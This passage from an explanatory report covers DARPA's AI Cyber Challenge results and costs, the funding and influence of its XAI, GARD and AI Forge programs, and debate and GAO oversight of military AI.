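The organizers planted flaws in the programs, most of them handmade and modeled on real ones from the past. They wrote new ones so that the language models could not have seen the answers in training. DARPA has published two sets of percentages for the same results:

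| Planted flaws | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, as first announced | Final, as corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 22 of 59 (37%) | 54 of 70 (77%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 of 59 (25%) | 43 of 70 (61%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |

In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the program manager, Carney, gave the total on stage as 70 flaws. According to an editor's note in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the competition's administrator later reviewed the count and reduced it to 63. DARPA gave no reason, but the other seven flaws were probably in unscored challenges. Carney's slides list 53 challenges from 28 code collections, while Zhang and colleagues list 48 from 24, having removed five unscored challenges for which the organizers had not supplied test programs.

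In its corrected announcement, DARPA also wrongly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that teams identified. That share is 80% (43 of 54), and the 68% is a share of all the planted flaws.

The improvement since the semifinal is large on either count, but the two events were not equally hard. Only the best teams reached the final, and they had more freedom in how they ran their systems. The final also dropped a semifinal rule that a team could submit a patch only for a flaw it had itself proved. Language models improved during the year as well. The totals combine the results of all seven teams, and no user would run seven systems. Trail of Bits, in second place, found 28 flaws and patched 19.

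The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, six in C programs and 12 in Java programs. Maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the six. Teams patched 11 of the 18, all in Java. Zhang and colleagues later used the full competition records and counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched. By their count, the systems patched about half of the real flaws they found and 80% of the planted ones. Planted flaws may therefore make repair look easier than it is, though the numbers are small.

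### What a repair cost

DARPA announced an average cost of about $152 per "competition task" and compared it with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Bounties range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Carney's slides define the $152 more precisely as the cost of each successful triggering input, patch, report assessment or bundle. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, which implies about 2,360 successes at that average.

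That is more than the number of distinct successes possible in the competition. If all seven teams had proved, patched and bundled each of the 63 planted and 25 real flaws, and had correctly judged all 13 outside reports, they would have had 7 × (3 × 88 + 13) = 1,939 successes. If DARPA divided total spending by successes, it must have counted repeated submissions for the same flaw. One team, Lacrosse, generated more than 1,200 triggering inputs for a single flaw before its system crashed, and these alone could account for half of the total.

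A bounty normally pays for one new flaw, so it should be compared with the cost per distinct flaw. Total spending was about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that teams patched. This overstates what a user would pay, because the teams duplicated each other's work. Trail of Bits spent $39,600 and patched 19 flaws, or about $2,100 each. That is still cheap for a security repair, but it is 14 times the advertised figure and excludes the cost of developing the system and having a person review the patches.

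### What worked and what failed

Zhang and colleagues include members of Team Atlanta and of Kudu Dynamics, one of the competition's organizers. They tested how hard the planted flaws were by trying basic tools on them under ideal conditions. An ordinary fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding assistant, patched 33 when given the inputs that triggered them. About half of the competition therefore required no special technology, partly because the organizers had deliberately made some flaws easy to find to test patching.

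The finalists' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, 14 of them in Java, and the researchers mainly credit the language models. Many programs accept only files in a complicated format, such as PDF. The fuzzer's random changes to a file usually make the program reject it at once, but a language model can work out the format from the code and build a valid file. The models did best with a hint, and 15 of the 22 flaws were in challenges that pointed to a recent change in the code.

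Reliability mattered more than clever methods in the final, which had seven phases. Trail of Bits' system stopped after the third phase and Theori's after the fourth. 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for inputs that triggered vulnerabilities, but earned little for patches because its submission software had a bug. Team Atlanta built most of its lead while its rivals' systems were idle. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that applied only the basic techniques, but did so reliably, would have finished in the top three.

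Patches that score well may still be wrong. Claude Code produced 53 patches in the researchers' tests, and 20 of them passed every automatic check but were found to be wrong when two people read them. Some, for example, stopped a program from running forever by adding an arbitrary limit, but left the underlying mistake in place. The finalists mostly did better, but the organizers also judged patches with triggering inputs and functional tests. As with TaxiNet, passing shows only that no failure occurred during the tests, so a maintainer might not accept all of the 43 successful repairs.

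### After the competition

All seven teams released their systems as open-source software, and DARPA and its partner agency offered another $1.4 million for putting the technology to use, but adoption was slow. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) reported in *OSS-CRS* that more than half a year later the systems were "largely unusable outside their original teams". Each depended on the competition's cloud setup, which the organizers had shut down. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines. Partial exceptions included a version of Trail of Bits' system that runs on a laptop.

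Chin and colleagues, most of them at Georgia Tech, built a common framework that lets such systems run on a single computer. They moved Atlantis to it and found ten new bugs, three of them of high severity, in eight open-source projects. In April 2026, Diecks announced in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation, had taken on the framework. OpenSSF also hosts another finalist's system and has formed a group to develop these tools. Teams have found bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and in the printing software CUPS, according to OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026).

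The finalists used models such as GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. Developers have since released far stronger ones, so the final's results are a poor guide to how many flaws AI can find in late 2026. The volume of reports had already become a problem for maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Chin and colleagues cite curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, whose maintainers closed their bug bounty after unconfirmed AI-written reports overwhelmed them. The maintainers of the video software FFmpeg complained that Google had sent them valid reports without patches. They called these reports "CVE slop", after the public catalog of known security flaws.

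A cyber reasoning system could help with both problems. An input that triggers a flaw lets a maintainer confirm it in minutes, and a patch gives them a starting point for the repair. But someone who knows the project still has to decide whether the patch fixes the cause or only stops the crash, and each flaw the systems find adds to that work.

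## Funding, influence on university research, and military purpose

DARPA advertised the prizes in the AI Cyber Challenge, but readers have to look up the cost of its ordinary research programs in the budget books it sends to Congress. The 2017 figure below comes from the February 2018 book, and the others from the March 2019 book, DARPA (2019).

| Fiscal year | XAI | Assured Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
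| 2017 | $11.1 million | None |
| 2018 | $17.4 million | $15.7 million |
| 2019 | $18.8 million | $17.5 million |
| 2020 (request) | $26.1 million | $25.6 million |
| Total | $73.4 million | $58.8 million |

The totals are approximate because the table stops a year before the XAI program ended in 2021, and because DARPA can end up with less than it requests. For example, it asked for $22.0 million for XAI in 2019, but a year later it put the figure at $18.8 million.

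The Department of Defense requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, when the program was ending, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. Intel, which led one of the GARD teams, described its part as a four-year effort, so the whole program probably cost several times $10 million.

XAI and Assured Autonomy were part of a budget project on AI and "human-machine symbiosis". They accounted for 48% of its spending in 2018 but 32% of the 2020 request. The project was to grow by $92 million over those two years, and about four-fifths of the increase was for other subjects, such as software that merges databases automatically.

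The 2018 budget comes to about $1.5 million for each of the twelve XAI teams. Newsroom America's *Department of War Awards $150 Million to 20 University Research Teams* (2026) reports an average award of $7.5 million over five years, also $1.5 million a year, from a general Department of Defense program for basic research. That program is not specifically for AI safety, and a dollar bought more in 2018, but the comparison suggests that XAI teams received about as much as other large university projects. Civilian agencies requested $973.5 million for AI research of all kinds in fiscal 2020, according to Federal Budget IQ (2019). The XAI and Assured Autonomy requests for that year together equal about 5% of that amount.

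DARPA's current spending on AI is harder to establish. Its fiscal 2023 request included $412 million for AI, a tenth of the agency's total, according to C4ISRNET's *DARPA budget request seeks to bolster critical defense technologies* (2022). For fiscal 2025, DefenseScoop reported a request of $310 million for AI Forward. Two workshops and a few small projects would cost far less than that, so the name probably covered other programs.

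The fiscal 2026 request has no comparable figure. HigherGov's *Information & Communications Technology* shows a request of zero for the budget line that had paid for XAI and Assured Autonomy. DARPA rearranged several parts of its budget that year, according to Forecast International's *DARPA’s Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026), so it probably moved the work to other accounts.

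Any total also depends on what counts as AI. Officials told DefenseScoop in 2024 that about 70% of DARPA's programs involved AI, machine learning or autonomy. Federal Budget IQ said that defense agencies do not publish detailed AI budgets. Some of DARPA's work is also classified. The program described in HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development* includes a project that funds classified work, with $974 million requested for 2026. Readers therefore cannot tell from the public figures how much DARPA spends on making AI trustworthy compared with making it more capable.

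### Network Dissection and the GARD tools

Network Dissection, a method that matches a network's units to concepts people recognize, is among the best-known results with XAI funding. Its creators at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology posted a first version in April 2017, a month before the XAI teams were due to start, so DARPA's money helped to extend an existing idea.

Some of the same researchers later applied the method to networks that generate pictures. When they switched off the units that matched "tree", trees disappeared from the output. This is better evidence than a match alone, because it shows that the units help produce the trees. In 2023 OpenAI studied the same question in text, using GPT-4 to write descriptions of the neurons in an older language model. The similarity does not prove that the earlier work led to OpenAI's, since researchers had been examining individual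 units before 2017.

DARPA's AI Forge research agenda says that many interpretability methods still show only that a feature mattered to a decision, and calls for methods that identify which internal mechanisms caused it.

GARD's influence is easier to trace because it produced software. In December 2021, DARPA released the program's testbed, datasets and tools to the public (DARPA, 2021). IBM had first released one of the tools, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, in 2018, the year before DARPA called for GARD proposals. GARD later helped pay for its development. The Armory testbed is more clearly a product of the program.

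Turek told DefenseScoop in 2024 that DARPA had also provided "some of those tools and capabilities" to the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), formed in 2022 to speed the adoption of AI. The office could adapt them to military needs and share them across the department. This is a transition as DARPA uses the term. Turek did not identify in those remarks any military system that the tools had made safer, so the remarks are evidence that the tools were delivered, but not that they were used.

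### What might have happened without DARPA

DARPA did not create the fields of explainable AI or adversarial attacks. LIME, the explanation method that RISE later outperformed, appeared in early 2016, before DARPA's call for XAI proposals. Researchers had described adversarial examples in image classifiers by 2013. When DARPA announced GARD, it referred to a "rapidly proliferating field of research" on attacks.

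In a program description quoted in Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019), the agency said the field seemed "increasingly pessimistic" about ever building effective defenses.

DARPA's contribution was probably greatest in work that other funders had less reason to support. Researchers get less credit for maintaining a testbed than for devising a new attack, and companies want to test their own products but gain little by building tests for their rivals. The XAI program's user studies are another example, because researchers can publish a new explanation method without testing it on anyone. Other funders might still have paid for some of this work, but it is impossible to tell how much from the programs' records.

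The case for public funding has changed since then. Much interpretability research now takes place at companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose researchers can examine the internals of their employers' largest models. Most university researchers lack that access and the computing power to train comparable models. AI Forge is partly an attempt to give them access.

### AI Forge

AI Forge is a joint program of DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF). The two agencies work with an AI center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The program came out of the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which called for DARPA to lead research on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness.

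In January 2026, eight leading AI companies met chief AI officers from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies at a workshop to agree on the most important problems. On June 1, DARPA published the result as 15 research challenges, five each on interpretability, robustness and control. One interpretability challenge is to find the cause of a failure that emerges only after a long series of interactions. One robustness challenge is to build systems that still work if an enemy has corrupted some of their training data. The control challenges are about how to keep AI systems acting as intended as they become more capable.

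DARPA received nearly 130 responses from universities. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, runs the competition. Each university may submit one proposal per cycle, and a governing council invites the best teams to a "Pitch Day". The winners then have 12 months to produce results they can demonstrate.

DARPA had told universities to expect projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, but the AI Forge rules capped first-cycle awards at $1.5 million, including overhead. An XAI team received about that much each year and could plan for four years. AI Forge's one-year awards suit groups that already have work under way, because a doctoral student usually needs several years to finish a thesis. The cap excludes cloud computing, for which teams submit a separate estimate. For a university group, access to cloud computing may be worth as much as the grant.

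The rules also determine who can benefit:

- **Results:** Teams are expected to release their work under permissive open-source licenses, which allow anyone to reuse it, including companies and foreign governments.
- **People:** Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project or serve as co-leaders. Other foreign researchers may take part, even as technical leads, but every foreign participant needs approval before the pitch stage. This requirement extends to permanent residents.

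The approval process can delay or exclude foreign students who might have helped write software that the license lets foreign laboratories use once it is finished. Screening can still protect the companies' models and the teams' unpublished information, but it may also discourage applications from university groups that rely on students from abroad.

AI Forge has not yet produced any results to judge. On August 26, 2026, its website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. By November 25, the program had begun a second cycle with nine challenges, but the website still listed no awards. Teams may have been chosen but not announced, since contract negotiations follow selection.

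The second cycle adds AI assurance as a fourth subject. It covers how to verify scientific results from AI systems that exceed human expertise, and how to keep the evidence for trusting a system up to date as conditions change. DARPA had already included both problems in the June agenda, listing the evaluation of scientific work under interpretability and the evidence for military missions under control.

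### The dispute over military purpose

DARPA justifies AI Forge by arguing that companies neglect problems with no immediate commercial payoff. Its examples include systems that act faster than people can supervise them, connect to old military equipment or must pass strict certification. The argument is reasonable for these cases but weaker for the three research subjects as a whole, because companies also need to understand and control their products and protect them from attack.

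DARPA also tells companies that taking part will increase their "national security credibility" and help them shape how the government verifies AI. The eight companies at the workshop therefore had a commercial interest in the agenda they helped write. The challenges may still be valid, but DARPA has a reason to have them reviewed by people without such an interest.

Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have welcomed the program as a way to get alignment research into government and military systems, where mistakes could be especially serious. NSF says the work will benefit national security and "ultimately, all Americans".

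*Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024), a critical study of military funding, examines the Department of Defense's calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023, focusing on those for AI researchers. It compares the language of basic research with the military aims in the same documents, then looks closely at a set of DARPA calls for battlefield AI. It concludes that funders and academics "enlist" each other, in that the military gains researchers for its goals while the researchers gain money and influence over the research agenda. It also argues that the label "basic research" lets academics avoid moral questions about how the military will use their work.

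Calls for proposals are good evidence of what a funder wants, but weaker evidence of what researchers went on to do or whether any weapon used the results. RISE, for example, came from a military program, but its published tests used ordinary photographs.

DARPA's budget books support the critics' view of the military's intentions. DARPA justified XAI by citing the "increasingly complex and sensitive missions" of future autonomous systems, and wrote that senior leaders would need to feel confident enough to deploy them. It expected Assured Autonomy to help the Defense Department field learning machines faster. DARPA was open about this purpose, since it published these statements and funded both programs as applied research rather than basic research.

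The criticism fits AI Forge better. Its sponsors include US Special Operations Command and US Cyber Command, but applicants who need approval for a foreign participant enter "Fundamental Research" as the classification level for the Pitch Day visit. A university researcher could easily treat such a project as general science, although its sponsors have particular military uses in mind. The military purpose is clearer in SABER, DARPA's program for attacking military AI to find its weaknesses. *DARPA aims to develop new framework for operational testing of AI-enabled systems* (Sherman, 2025) describes SABER's subject as AI meant for combat.

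One answer to the critics is that the armed forces will use AI whether or not academics help, and that unreliable AI kills more people by mistake. Most opponents of military AI would presumably want it to obey the rule in CLARA against striking near a school bus. Another answer is that the results are public and protect civilian systems too.

Neither answer fully meets the objection, because greater reliability can also lead to greater use. If a better classifier halved the errors per strike, and commanders therefore used it for three times as many strikes, total errors would rise by half. Whether research on trust reduces harm depends on how much more the military relies on AI as a result, which none of the programs' experiments measured.

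### How the department applies its own principles

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the department's approach to "Responsible AI" in October 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a large body of guidance. The department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, added six priority areas in 2021 and set out 64 lines of work in 2022. In February 2026 it counted 378 uses of AI.

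Faster adoption was always part of the policy. According to the 2022 plan, trustworthy systems would overcome people's hesitation and so speed up the use of AI. DARPA gave Congress the same reasoning for the XAI program.

A January 2026 strategy changed the emphasis, calling for an "AI first" fighting force and setting new timelines for development. It also stated that Responsible AI means using models without supplier policies that might limit lawful military applications. This wording removes restraints that an AI company might impose. It is compatible with the ethical principles, which concern restraints that the department places on itself. The department can refuse a company's conditions and still test its systems carefully, but it then depends more on its own checks.

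GAO found weaknesses in those checks. The CDAO, which oversees Responsible AI across the department, has a forum where officials are meant to discuss and resolve problems. GAO recommended defining the forum's roles, responsibilities and how often it meets, and addressing the office's shortage of suitable staff. In August 2025 the department also moved the CDAO down a level, so it no longer reported directly to the deputy secretary.

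GAO had earlier recommended that the department set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce. The department partly agreed and planned to assign codes to the relevant jobs by September 2026, but said it needed more money. GAO had received no further information by September 2025.

The October review covers guidance and oversight, not whether particular military systems are reliable. It is relevant to the value of DARPA's work because the CDAO received GARD's tools. Someone still has to devise new attacks for each defense, and the department has not yet identified the kind of specialist staff this requires.
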